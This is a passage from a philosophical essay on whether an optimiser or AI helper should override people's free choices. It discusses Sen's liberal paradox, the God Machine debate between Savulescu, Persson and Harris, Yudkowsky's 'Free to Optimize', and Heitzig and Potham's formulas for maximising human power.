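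2. "Lewd reads it" and "no one reads it" differ only in whether Lewd reads. She prefers to, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "no one reads it".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". If society should follow a unanimous preference, "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it".

The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, it ranks another higher. Dropping any one of the steps removes the circularity. Without Prude's say over his own reading, society's ranking is the same as Lewd's, and without Lewd's say over hers, it is the same as Prude's. Without unanimity, "Lewd reads it" comes first.

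That is also what happens if the two are left free. Prude doesn't read the book and Lewd does, although both would have preferred that Prude read it and Lewd didn't. To get this result, Sen assumed only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of outcomes, that people may have any preferences, and that society follows unanimous preferences. Economists call this last condition the Pareto principle, and it is much weaker than utilitarianism because it never weighs one person's gain against another's loss.

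An optimiser that maximised satisfied preferences would never choose "Lewd reads it", because both people prefer "Prude reads it". If each person's first choice scores 10, second 5 and third 0, the totals are 15 for "Prude reads it", 10 for "no one reads it" and 5 for "Lewd reads it", which is what happens if they are left free. The optimiser would make Prude read a book he hates and keep it from Lewd, who wants to read it.

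One way to avoid the conflict is to ignore preferences about what other people read. That leaves only Prude's wish not to read the book and Lewd's wish to read it, and both can be satisfied. The economist James Mirrlees, a utilitarian, suggested disregarding some of the unhappiness people feel about what others do, when they could simply decide not to feel it. Sen and Williams doubt that a theory revised like this is still utilitarian. If Lewd's reading makes Prude miserable, a hedonist has to count that misery. Leaving it out requires a reason other than welfare, such as Lewd's right to choose her own books.

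### Contracts and rules of the game

Another reply is that Prude and Lewd can agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't, an outcome they both prefer. Nozick's rights allow this because people can waive them, as boxers waive their right not to be hit. On this view, the unwelcome result arises because Prude and Lewd have no agreement, and an optimiser could offer to draw one up.

The deal might not last. Once Lewd has promised not to read the book, Prude would rather not read it either, so somebody would have to check that he does. If enforcing the contract is unpleasant enough, they may prefer not to sign it. The reply works only if they are free to choose whether to sign. Allan Gibbard proposed that a person automatically forfeits a right when using it would block an outcome that everyone prefers. Cote objects that this can take away someone's right to decide what to write in his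 own diary because of what another person would like him to write.

Nozick thought the mistake was to treat a right as a power to rank outcomes. He saw a right as the freedom to make a choice without interference, with the outcome following from everyone's choices. Cote illustrates the advantage of this view with an example from the economist Robert Sugden. Liz and Ken each decide whether to write about politics in their diaries. Ken wants the two diaries to match, and Liz wants them to differ. If each had the final say over every pair of outcomes that differ only in his or her own diary, Ken would rule out both outcomes where the diaries differ and Liz would rule out both where they match. No outcome would remain, even without the Pareto principle. On Nozick's view, both rights can be respected by letting Liz and Ken each choose what to write.

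Economists therefore often model rights as the rules of a game, which set what each player may do. Liz and Ken have their rights as long as nobody stops them from writing, whether or not the diaries match. In this model, Prude and Lewd's rights don't form a circle either, because neither person ranks outcomes for society.

The change of model removes the contradiction, but Prude and Lewd still end up with an outcome that both rank below another. Cote proves a version of Sen's result for rights against interference. If everyone prefers an outcome that violates someone's rights to one that doesn't, a society cannot both respect those rights and follow the preference. In his starkest case, a slave is so broken by his treatment that he prefers slavery. His master prefers it too, so freeing him goes against a unanimous preference. Few people would take that as a reason to leave him enslaved, and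 the example makes following a unanimous preference seem much less harmless than it does when the choice is about who reads a novel.

An optimiser that respected such limits could still follow unanimous preferences among the options that violate nobody's rights. It could, for instance, tell Prude and Lewd about a novel they would both enjoy.

### Whether a limit needs a value behind it

Consequentialists also find side constraints puzzling because, if freedom is valuable, it seems we should produce as much of it as possible, and if it isn't, it is unclear why anyone should have to respect it. In *Utility and Rights*, Frey (1984) questions what "cutting edge" moral rights could have in a strictly consequentialist ethics. A right that matches the calculation of consequences adds nothing to it, and a right that conflicts with the calculation needs some other support.

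Pellegrino offers one answer. He holds that freedom makes other things more valuable without being a good itself, and compares it with teasing between friends, which would be offensive from a stranger. The jokes have no value of their own, but they bring out the trust and good humour that make the friendship good. They also aren't a means to the friendship the way a train is a means of visiting a friend.

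Pellegrino's view explains how freedom could matter without being one more item in the total, but it gives people no protection when they choose badly. He holds that freedom makes good choices better and bad choices worse, so that doing wrong freely is worse than doing it under coercion. Suppose a good project is worth 10 to someone who had no choice and 15 to someone who chose it freely, while a bad one is worth −10 and −15. An optimiser would have reason to leave people free when they are about to choose well, and an extra reason to stop them when they are about to choose badly. The view explains why the optimiser should not run everyone's life, but it does not make freedom a side constraint, because the optimiser can still weigh freedom by its effects on the value of other things.

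Defenders of side constraints answer more directly that valuing something doesn't always mean producing more of it. A woman who values keeping her promises does not make dozens of trivial ones so that she can keep more, or break one to get two other people to keep theirs. She treats a promise as settling what she may do. Likewise, the bank can value its customers' freedom by leaving their decisions to them.

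A utilitarian will say that promises matter because people need to rely on one another, and that a general rule against breaking them is useful because people are bad at spotting exceptions. An optimiser that never misjudged an exception would have less use for the rule. Anyone who wants people's freedom to limit even that optimiser must say that a competent adult's authority over her own life is itself the reason to respect her choices. Critics will call this a mere assertion, but utilitarians don't usually derive the claim that we should maximise welfare from anything deeper either. Defenders of the limit can refuse to justify it by its results without making it mysterious. Their position is harder to defend when they say that no result, however terrible, could justify crossing the limit.

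### What the bank may do by Friday

If the woman's right is a right to decide, the bank's fake error message would violate it even if she never found out. A three-day "cooling-off period" would also violate it, because a delay past Friday would have the same effect as a refusal. Giving her a share of the money the bank had saved her would not justify blocking the transfer.

The bank may still phone her, tell her what the accounts contain and advise her strongly not to invest. It may also make sure that she understands the risk and that nobody is impersonating her, since the right protects only her own decisions. If she then says yes, a strict limit requires the bank to send the money, even though it knows how badly the investment will turn out. Her later regret at investing, or her gratitude for a blocked transfer, would not show whether the bank had wronged her.

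When she opened the account, the bank could have asked whether she wanted it to block any investment that was almost certain to fail. If she had agreed, and still wanted the safeguard, blocking the transfer would prevent the loss and respect even a strict limit. But she may change her mind on Thursday. If her earlier instruction is binding, the bank will be overruling her current decision to invest. If she can cancel it at any time, the safeguard will protect her from careless mistakes, but not from one she is determined to make.

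## An infallible preventer of wrongdoing: the God Machine dispute

The woman has a right to decide what to do with her own savings, but nobody has a similar right to decide whether a neighbour lives or dies. Few defenders of side constraints would object to a bystander who stopped a murder. Hayek's concession about omniscience implies that if the bystander could foresee every decision, ignorance would not be a reason to leave the murderer free either. The case for removing the freedom to err should therefore be strongest when the error is a grave wrong to someone else and the agent preventing it is infallible.

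In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, the philosophers Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined a computer that prevents such wrongs without fail. They had argued for using drugs and other biomedical means to make people morally better. John Harris, a philosopher at the University of Manchester, had objected that this would take away people's freedom, and the machine became a test case in their dispute.

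### What the machine does

The God Machine monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. When it detects that a man is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, it makes him change his mind or forget the idea. If he changes his mind, he believes he did so on his own. The machine does not interfere with plans for lesser wrongs, such as petty theft.

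Persson and Savulescu (2016) explain this restriction in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*. They think interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself, so it is justified only when it prevents something worse. Suppose changing someone's mind does 60 units of harm, a murder does 10,000 and a bicycle theft does 20. The machine should then prevent the murder but allow the theft.

They also suggest that an elected assembly could review borderline cases, and that the case for preventing a lesser wrong grows stronger if it becomes common. The second claim doesn't follow from these figures. If each interference does 60 units of harm and each theft does 20, every prevented theft adds a net 40 units of harm, so preventing a thousand thefts is a thousand times worse than preventing one.

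The frequency of a wrong matters if the harm of preventing it comes from losing the option, whether or not anyone tries to use it. Suppose being unable to steal bicycles does the people of a town 5,000 units of harm a year in total, and each theft would do 20. The machine should allow the thefts if there would be 100 a year, doing 2,000 units of harm, but prevent them if there would be 400, doing 8,000. A crime wave could therefore justify preventing even petty theft, but the machine also harms people when it never acts.

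### Harris's freedom to fall

The phrase "freedom to fall" comes from Book III of *Paradise Lost*, where Milton's God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris used it in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), before Savulescu and Persson published the God Machine thought experiment. He was answering their earlier argument that a single person with a biological weapon might soon be able to kill millions, and that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective.

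Harris replied that God could have made people unable to fall, but only by taking away their freedom. He thinks freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. Without the freedom to fall, he argues, "good cannot be a choice", and there is no virtue in doing what one must. He prefers education, which gives people reasons not to do wrong but leaves them able to do it.

Harris's claim about choice is too strong, since a donor who can give only to a hospital or a school still chooses something good. Like Herstein, he needs the narrower claim that nobody can choose good over evil unless evil is available. The God Machine leaves people that choice in most of life and prevents only the gravest wrongs, which most people never seriously consider.

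### The free-will defence

Thomas Douglas, replying to Harris in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, notes that a similar thought underlies the free-will defence of belief in God. According to the argument from evil, an all-powerful, all-knowing and benevolent God would not allow people to do evil. Defenders answer that he allows it because the freedom to do evil is worth more than the harm it leads to.

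The defence needs a good that even God could not produce without leaving people free to do evil. Strength of character would not be enough, because an all-powerful God could give people strong characters. For the same reason, Mill's argument that people learn from their mistakes would not excuse God, although it may excuse a parent. Harris proposes such a good, because he holds that choosing good over evil is logically impossible when evil is unavailable.

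The philosopher J. L. Mackie questioned the defence in 1955. He asked why, if people can freely choose well on one occasion, God could not have made people who freely choose well every time. The usual reply is that God cannot settle in advance what people will freely choose. This reply works only if earlier causes do not determine free choices. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier causes determined it. Harris has written that he thinks "some version of compatibilism is probably right", so he cannot easily dismiss Mackie's question.

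Harris can still distinguish Mackie's people from people under the God Machine. Mackie's people could kill if they wanted to, but they never want to. Under the machine, someone who wants to kill cannot. Diéguez and Véliz, in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, point out that homicide has become much rarer in Europe over the centuries, partly because of better education and living standards, and that it would be absurd to think this has made Europeans less free. Harris can agree, because Europeans can still commit murder.

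### The mechanism that never acts

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu first replied that people who always try to do right are not necessarily less free than people who sometimes fail to. In their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they went further and argued that a person can deserve praise for a good decision even if she could not have made a bad one.

Persson and Savulescu adapt an example that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones plans to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith shot and has secretly arranged to make Jones do it if Jones hesitates, but Jones shoots Smith without hesitating. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed. Persson and Savulescu imagine a mechanism in someone's brain that would make her decide to do the right thing if she were about to decide to do wrong. She weighs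 the reasons and decides on her own to do the right thing, so the mechanism never acts. She seems to deserve as much praise as anyone else who makes the same decision for the same reasons.

This argument is convincing about praise. If a woman spares an enemy out of pity, she deserves the same credit even if a machine would have stopped her from killing him. Her case also answers Harris's remark about virtue, since she isn't acting rightly just because she has to. But the argument covers only people on whom the machine never acts. A man deserves no credit for sparing his neighbour if the machine changed his mind.

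It also matters when the mechanism acts. Suppose it acts before a decision, on a sign that the person is about to choose wrongly. If the sign guarantees the decision, anyone who thinks free choices must be undetermined will deny that the choice was free. If it doesn't, the person could still have decided otherwise, so she had an alternative. The God Machine avoids this problem when it acts just after a decision, because the man can still decide to kill and the machine only stops him from carrying it out.

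*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* argues instead that people living under the machine seem unable to give anyone warranted praise for not committing a grave wrong, because they cannot tell who deserves it. But uncertainty need not rule out praise. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city become angry enough each year to consider killing someone, that 950 of them would calm down without help, and that the machine changes the minds of the other 50. Anyone who remembers calming down is at least 95% likely to have done it herself. That may be enough for her friends to think well of her, even though she can never be sure that she calmed down without the machine.

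### The locked room

Harris had a different complaint, which he made in an earlier reply quoted in Pugh (2017), *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*: "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty." In his book *How to Be Good*, Harris compared the person with the mechanism in her brain to someone in a room that she doesn't know is locked, who may want to stay but is not free to leave.

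Persson and Savulescu agree that the woman in the locked room isn't free to leave, but insist that she stays freely. She thinks the door is open, so she deliberates exactly as she would if it were. They add a case where she doesn't know whether the door is locked and decides not to check, because she wants to stay anyway. She could have checked, so her decision not to is free. They think it would be odd if whether she stays freely depended on a fact she freely chose not to find out.

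The example comes from John Locke, who described a man who stays in a locked room because he wants to talk to someone there. Locke thought the man stays voluntarily but isn't free to leave. Under this distinction, both sides can be right. The lock doesn't affect the woman's reasons or make her choice less her own, but it limits what she can do even while she wants to stay, because she couldn't leave if the building caught fire.

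Harris also claimed that their view would refute the principle that people ought to do only what they can do. They reply that the woman in the room can stay, so it may be true that she ought to stay even if she can do nothing else. This answer seems right, but it concerns her obligation, and she still cannot leave the room.

### Ivan Karamazov and the victims

The argument from an idle mechanism cannot justify a machine that sometimes acts, so Persson and Savulescu appeal to the people it would save. Harris had called the machine "a million times worse than Milton's God", who permits evil for the sake of freedom. They reply by citing Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who tells his brother about a couple who systematically abuse their small daughter. People say that such things must happen for anyone to know good and evil, and Ivan asks why anyone should know them "when it costs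 so much".

They had made the same point more plainly in 2012. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a 2014 review of the arguments, quotes their claim that the absence of victims of serious crime would outweigh any loss of freedom under the machine. This argument doesn't depend on Frankfurt. On this argument, the abuser does lose something when the machine changes his mind, but his loss is tiny compared with what his daughter would suffer.

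Ivan's story is also about who suffers for the freedom to do evil. Even if that freedom made all other lives richer, the child would get none of the benefit. This objection resembles Nozick's complaint against sacrificing one person to benefit others. A strict defender of side constraints could answer that a bystander who fails to stop the couple isn't using their daughter. But the defender has no reason to protect the couple either, because they have no right to torture her. His better objection is that the machine interferes with everyone else by reading their minds.

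Harris also objected that nobody could learn from moral mistakes under the machine. Persson and Savulescu point out that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as petty theft and tax evasion. They admit that some lessons might come only from terrible acts, but think preventing those acts is worth losing the lessons. This is surely right about torture, since nobody would let a man torture one child so that he might learn to treat the next better.

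Harris compared living under the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu find this a wild exaggeration and compare it to accepting laws. But they concede that the machine goes further than law, because people can break a law if they are willing to risk punishment. Being able to break laws is valuable when the laws are unjust, as it was for people who hid fugitive slaves. An infallible machine would not have stopped those people, because it prevents what is gravely wrong, not whatever is illegal.

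### The cancelled passport and the swapped pills

Harris (2016) replied eleven days later in *Moral Blindness*. He imagines that officials have secretly cancelled a woman's passport. She has no plans to travel, but she is proud of her passport and finds it reassuring. He thinks it would be odd to say that the cancellation does her no harm as long as she never travels or finds out.

The passport example shows that a block can take something from a person even if it is never used and every choice she makes is free and praiseworthy. She loses the freedom to travel, and with it the security of having somewhere to go if things turn bad at home. She still feels secure, but she is mistaken. Hedonists would have to say that she has lost nothing unless she tries to leave.

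But the example doesn't match the God Machine closely. A passport is valuable because most journeys are worth making or at least permissible. If officials instead left it valid for every journey except one to commit a massacre, few people would think its owner had lost anything that mattered. The secret cancellation is a good objection to the claim that an idle block never takes anything away, but it works poorly against a machine that blocks only murder, torture and rape.

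Another of Harris's examples has the same weakness. He asks whether the machine would wrong him if it erased his Italian while he slept and he died without ever trying to speak it. The machine clearly would take something from him, but the ability to speak Italian is a good one.

Harris's point about security also supports the machine, because unused protection has value if unused freedom does. Someone whom nobody ever attacks is still safer if nobody could attack her, just as Harris's traveller is freer with a valid passport that she never uses. People who knew about the machine could walk home at night without fear, and even those who didn't know would be secure.

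Harris's example of the pills is a harder case. He notes that many seriously ill people keep enough painkillers to end their lives in case they need to. He imagines that the machine has secretly replaced the painkillers with sugar pills. The patients die naturally without ever wanting to take the pills, but they have lost control over the time and manner of their deaths. Harris quotes Cassius in *Julius Caesar*, who says he can always escape tyranny by ending his own life.

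Unlike a murderer, these patients would not obviously harm anyone else, and many people think they have a right to decide. The case therefore shows that people can value the security of having an option they hope never to use. Harris says his opponents' machine would swap the pills too, but this is unfair. They designed it to prevent atrocities against others, and they limit their ban on killing to innocent people who do not consent.

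In a last short reply, *Enharrisment* (2016), Persson and Savulescu say openly that the God Machine undermines freedom and that it isn't a moral enhancement, because it prevents bad behaviour without making people morally better. They think it might still be justified, because freedom has to be balanced against other values, such as well-being. Harris and his opponents therefore agree that a block can reduce freedom even if it never intervenes, but disagree about how much the lost freedom is worth.

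### Why freedom should outweigh right conduct

Pugh thinks Harris never adequately explains why the freedom to fall should be worth more than what he calls moral conformity, meaning conduct that matches people's moral reasons. This is hardest to explain for acts of extreme violence, which there are strong reasons to prevent and which people seem to lose little by not being free to commit.

A critic of the machine might try to show that it interferes with the wrong kind of freedom. Pugh distinguishes freedom of choice (the freedom to decide what to do) from freedom of action (the freedom to do it). His example is Alex, a violent young man in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. After undergoing a treatment, Alex still forms violent intentions but becomes too sick to carry them out. If the treatment had changed his desires so that he never decided to attack anyone, it would have affected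 his freedom of choice.

Christoph Bublitz thinks that preventing a murder easily justifies limiting freedom of action, but that limiting freedom of choice is deeply problematic. On his view, a machine that jammed a would-be murderer's gun would be better than one that changed the man's mind, because it would save the victim and still let the man decide for himself whether to try to kill.

Harris can't accept this compromise, because he thinks a decision that can't lead to action is barren. Pugh suggests an Aristotelian reading of Harris that explains why. For Aristotle, the best human life consists of acting virtuously, not just having a virtuous character. If the machine ensures that nobody commits murder, a person's decision not to kill makes no difference to whether her enemy lives. Harris could then say that everyone, including people who have no wish to kill, loses some of the responsibility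 that a good life requires.

This account of responsibility seems too demanding. Suppose a swimmer saves a drowning child, and a lifeguard would have saved him a moment later if the swimmer hadn't. The child would have lived either way, but the swimmer is still responsible for rescuing him. Pugh similarly suggests that responsibility may require only that it is up to a person whether she does something herself, not whether it happens at all. Others, following Frankfurt, deny that responsibility requires any alternatives.

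Pugh adds that Aristotle's good life also requires goods such as friends and wealth, which other people's crimes can take away. So even if the machine made good lives slightly less virtuous, it could make them possible for many people who would otherwise have been victims. The Aristotelian reading also will not persuade hedonists.

Pugh also tests Harris's view against Neil Levy's parity principle, which requires us to judge a way of changing behaviour by its costs and benefits, not by whether it acts on the brain. Societies already take away freedom of action by imprisoning people, sometimes only because they seem likely to offend again. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why the machine is worse, since it would let the same person stay at home and remove only the option of committing an atrocity. Harris cannot reply that prison leaves the person's mind alone, because he gives so much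 weight to freedom of action.

The philosopher John Danaher suggests that moral freedom is not good in itself but makes good deeds better and bad deeds worse, much as Pellegrino thought freedom did. In the city where 1,000 people a year consider killing someone, suppose that freedom adds 1 to the value of each of the 950 decisions not to kill and makes each of the 50 murders worse by 100. Freedom then adds 950 and takes away 5,000, before we count the harm to the victims. If the same people were instead deciding whether to return a lost umbrella, and freedom made each of the 50 thefts worse by only 1, it would add 950 and take away 50.

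So Danaher's view supports a machine restricted to grave wrongs without assuming that interference is bad in itself. It might even support the machine more strongly than these figures do. If Frankfurt is right, the 950 people who calm down by themselves still decide freely under the machine, so their decisions may keep their extra value.

### Who writes the machine's rules

In *Better living through chemistry*, a reply to Savulescu and Persson, Robert Sparrow argues that the machine could make people unfree even if it acted only when they chose wrongly. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them. Sparrow accepts that moral enhancement might in theory be justified even where it threatened freedom, but he thinks people would be much more likely to use such technology for ill than for good.

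The elected assembly would be a partial answer, since people have less reason to fear a power they control. But Persson and Savulescu want the machine to prevent some acts permanently, such as torturing innocent people, and to permit others permanently. The machine would interfere if the assembly's members were about to vote to change either list. Persson and Savulescu defend this by noting that democracies can make terrible choices, as Germany did in 1933. That is a good reason to protect the rules against bad legislators, but the machine would then control the assembly on the questions that matter most.

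A machine can predict every decision perfectly and still do great harm if its rules are wrong. Harris imagines one that decides sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and so arranges for all future children to be born without either. The children would never know what they were missing. To rule this out, we have to assume the machine is infallible about ethics as well as about what people will do. This is a much larger assumption, because there is no agreed way to check whether a moral judgement is correct.

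### Whether the defence covers self-regarding errors

Frankfurt's argument, which is part of the case for the machine, applies equally to a mechanism that prevents murder and a bank that prevents bad investments. If another customer reads the restaurant's accounts and decides not to invest, she deserves credit for her prudence even if the bank would have stopped her anyway.

The argument from victims doesn't apply to the woman with the restaurant, because she would lose her own money through her own choice, whereas Ivan's child never agreed to suffer for anyone's freedom. Persson and Savulescu argue that a right to autonomy does not include a right to commit atrocities, but this gives no reason to think that it excludes a right to make bad investments. Interviewed by Protopapadakis in *Ethical Minefields and the Voice of Common Sense*, Savulescu said that people should decide for themselves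 how much suffering they experience. He would admire someone who chose to run a gruelling marathon, but he thought forcing someone to run on a treadmill was entirely different.

A utilitarian could still extend the machine's work to harm people do to themselves, because a loss of welfare counts the same whoever causes it. The machine would not interfere with the woman's investment if changing her mind would do more harm than losing her savings, but it would stop a man from drinking antifreeze. Someone who thinks the woman has a right to decide would not let the machine change her mind even to prevent a much larger loss.

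The claim that the machine restricts freedom only slightly also becomes less plausible. Most people never decide to commit murder, so the machine would hardly ever act on them. But people make self-regarding errors all the time, in what they buy, whom they date and how late they stay up. A machine that prevented all of these would change people's minds every day, and they would no longer run their own lives in any meaningful sense. To avoid this, it would have to ignore most errors, as the God Machine ignores petty theft.

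Changing the woman's mind would also be worse in one way than sending her a fake error message. After the error message she still wants to invest, so a desire theorist can say that the bank has frustrated her desire. After the machine has acted, she wants to keep her savings and does. On a theory that counts only the desires she ends up with, she has lost nothing, even though the machine has replaced her judgement with its own. This hardly matters with a murderer, because nobody thinks his desire to kill deserves much protection.

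Harris's pills are a better test of self-regarding freedom than his passport. Suppose the optimiser knows that a patient will never be better off dead but might take the pills in a moment of panic. If it secretly swaps them for harmless ones, it removes the danger and leaves her the comfort of thinking she could use them. Her safety and comfort are intact, so anyone who still thinks the optimiser wronged her must think the decision was hers to make, even if she would have made it badly.

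## Ways of helping that leave outcomes to people's choices

An optimiser could let people make their own decisions and still help them a lot by giving them money, telling them things they didn't know, or changing the rules so that their mistakes do less harm. But some kinds of help weaken the link between what people choose and what happens to them, even when all their options remain open.

### The gift of $250

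In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, imagines an AI that predicts you will make $999,750 if it leaves you alone. Its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. You then earn $999,750, as you would have anyway.

On one view, this help is trivial, because you made 99.975% of the money yourself. On the other, your work made no difference to how much you ended up with, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the full $1,000,000.

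The disagreement is about what "if you hadn't worked" means. Someone who thinks the help was trivial imagines that the AI has already given you $250 and left, so you would have only $250 if you stopped working. Someone who thinks your work made no difference imagines that you were never going to work, and that the AI knew it.

Yudkowsky compares this with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box and leave a second box containing $1,000. People who leave the second box treat their decision as if it determines what the predictor did earlier. By the same reasoning, deciding not to work would have brought you a bigger gift.

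Now suppose the AI gives you $1,000,000 however much you are going to earn:

| What you would earn on your own | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives you $1,000,000 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

A flat gift of $1,000,000 is 4,000 times as large as a $250 top-up that brings your earnings to $1,000,000, but it may interfere less with your life, because every dollar you earn still makes you a dollar richer. With the top-up, your work doesn't change how much money you end up with unless you would earn more than $1,000,000.

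Governments face a similar choice between a benefit that falls by a dollar for every dollar the claimant earns and a basic income that everyone keeps regardless of earnings. The first costs much less but gives claimants little reason to work. Claimants at least know the rule, whereas someone who didn't know about the AI might work for years without changing the result.

Yudkowsky also worries about people who know about the help. If they think it is completely reliable, they may stop using their own strength, as some children with large trust funds do. An AI might avoid this by hiding how reliable its help is, but he objects that people can want to steer their own lives, not just to believe that they do.

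### Caring about how the helper decides

Suppose the AI gives you $1,000,000 because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. You receive the same gift and do the same work as before, but now the AI has chosen the total. So anyone who objects to the $250 should also object to this gift, but accept an identical one from an AI that wasn't aiming for a particular total.

Yudkowsky raises the objection that it seems unreasonable to ask a helper to satisfy a preference about how it reaches its decisions as well as about what it does. He replies that people sometimes care how a result comes about. He cares whether he makes his own way in life, for example, though he wouldn't mind who cured cancer as long as somebody did.

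A reader's comment under the post makes the preference seem less odd. It suggests that the important thing is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard, rather than how it reasoned. People often care about what someone would have done in other circumstances. For example, a boy who beats his father at chess wants to know that his father wouldn't have let him win, even if his father played his best throughout. A father who was ready to let him win could have made exactly the same moves as one who wasn't.

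The boy can learn what his father is like over many games, but it is much harder to check what an AI would have done with a life you didn't lead. Yudkowsky treats the preference for freedom as one of the things people want, which makes freedom part of welfare but not a limit on what the helper may do. So a helper that maximised satisfied desires could still override that preference to satisfy stronger ones.

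### Better rules and no rescues

Yudkowsky's solution comes from law. He used to find it strange that judges follow old decisions when later judges know more. He changed his mind when he learned that following precedent makes the law predictable, so people can sign contracts and make plans. On this view, a judge's job is to provide conditions in which people can improve their own lives, not to produce the best result in every case.

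A powerful helper could do the same by giving people a world with better rules and then leaving them alone. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. Gravity, for example, makes no exceptions, so engineers have learned to work with it when they design aeroplanes instead of asking for it to be suspended. Yudkowsky offers this kind of help as a minimum standard that any alternative should match, though he doesn't claim it is the best possible.

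Suppose a new law refunded 60% of what people lose when a small business fails. The woman with the restaurant would then risk losing 20 instead of 50, and the expected value of investing would rise from −42.5 to 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 20 = −14. Investing would still be a mistake, but a much smaller one, and she would still be free to make it.

A 90% refund would reduce her loss to 5 and make investing worth 0.25 to her, slightly better than staying out. The restaurant would be just as likely to fail, but other people would bear most of the loss. A rule that reduces people's losses from their own errors far enough can encourage them to make errors at everyone else's expense.

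The ban on rescues is harder to accept. Suppose a child wades into a river, and the helper knows she will drown and could lift her out without giving anything up. Taken literally, the proposal requires the helper to do nothing. The value of living by one's own strength can't justify that, because the child can't live that way if she drowns.

The helper could instead have made a rule that young children always float. This would be as stable and easy to understand as gravity, and it would save the child without a special rescue. But people can be harmed in so many ways that nobody could learn a separate rule for each. Yudkowsky complains that modern law is already too complex to learn, and a commenter on his post suggests that one person should be able to read all of it in a month. If the helper's rules had to be that short, it could prevent the worst and most common disasters but would have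 to let others happen.

His proposal therefore deals more with how to prevent errors than with which ones to prevent. Even the God Machine might satisfy it if everyone knew about the machine and its list of forbidden acts was short and fixed. People could then plan around the impossibility of murder as they plan around gravity. But his proposal clearly rules out a helper that secretly decides, case by case, whose choices to change.

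### When choosing the rules settles the results

A helper that foresees everything knows what will happen under each possible set of rules. If it picks the set with the best results, it may seem to have chosen everyone's future after all.

How far this is true depends on how many people the rules cover. Suppose the helper can switch twenty rules on or off, which gives it about a million possible codes. If only one person lived under them, it might find a code that led her to make the right choice on twenty occasions. With a million people under the same code, it couldn't do this for everyone. It would have to choose the code for its overall results, and it would hardly ever have chosen a different code if one person had decided differently. Each person's own choices would therefore still make a difference to their life, which the $250 policy doesn't allow. General rules protect people in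 this way only if the helper can't add an exception for each of them.

Another reader doubted that the improved rules could be simple. A rule against cruelty, for example, would need something intelligent to apply it, and people might end up living under a mind they didn't understand. A commenter replied that the rules only need to be predictable. A judge's reasoning is complicated, but other people can often predict it because they think in similar ways. The commenter accepted that something much more intelligent than a human would be harder to predict.

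### Human power as the objective

A helper could also aim directly at what people are able to do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should maximise human power instead of welfare. The robot in the off-switch game tried to learn what a person wanted, but theirs doesn't try to guess anyone's actual goals. It asks how many of the goals people might have they could achieve. Their formula for one person's power is:

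*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*

- *g* is a goal the person might have, such as owning a flat, and Σ adds up the results for all her possible goals.
- *V*(*g*) is the robot's estimate of her chance of achieving that goal if she had it. The estimate allows for her mistakes, other people's behaviour, the robot's own behaviour and any delay.
- *ζ* is a number greater than 1 that gives more weight to goals she can achieve reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.
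- log₂ expresses the total in bits, so her power rises by one bit each time the total doubles.

Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of two goals she chooses has a total of 1² + 1², or 2, which is one bit of power. Someone with a 50% chance of achieving each of four goals has a total of 4 × 0.5², or 1, which is zero bits. Counting options alone would rank the second person higher.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep this formula but discount delay slightly differently, and call the result *I*. They also prove that *I* follows from a list of conditions. One is that adding a goal the person can't reach leaves her power unchanged. Another is that her total power over two unrelated parts of her life is the sum of her power over each.

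They then combine the power of everyone affected:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*)

Σ sums over all the people, and a higher *ξ* gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose *ξ* is 1 and two people have one bit each. The sum is ½ + ½, so *P* is 0. If one of them drops to zero bits, her share of the sum rises from ½ to 1, and *P* falls below 0 however much power the other gains. The robot therefore can't justify taking away one person's last choice between two options by giving the other more power. If *ξ* is 2, it can't justify this even by giving more power to three people who start with one bit each.

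The final step covers the future:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ *γ*ᵗ 2^(−*ηP*ₜ))^*ρ*]

*P*ₜ is people's combined power *t* steps from now, and Σ sums over all the steps. *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. A higher *η* makes the robot avoid periods when people have very little power, and a higher *ρ* makes it avoid uncertainty. E is the average over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

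The robot usually picks actions that lead to a high *L*, but not always the highest. Heitzig and Potham call this "soft" maximisation. They expect their formula to miss something important about power, and a robot that fully maximised it might sacrifice whatever it left out.

The only test so far is a small one in the 2025 paper, in which a simulated person on a grid wants to reach a square behind a locked door that only the robot can open. The robot doesn't know where she wants to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of her way. This shows that a robot can be useful to someone without knowing her goal. But the simulated person couldn't seriously harm herself, so the test provides little evidence about the freedom to err. The 2026 paper analyses simple models and has no experiments. Both papers call for independent attempts to find faults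 in the approach.

### How the robot treats someone about to make a mistake

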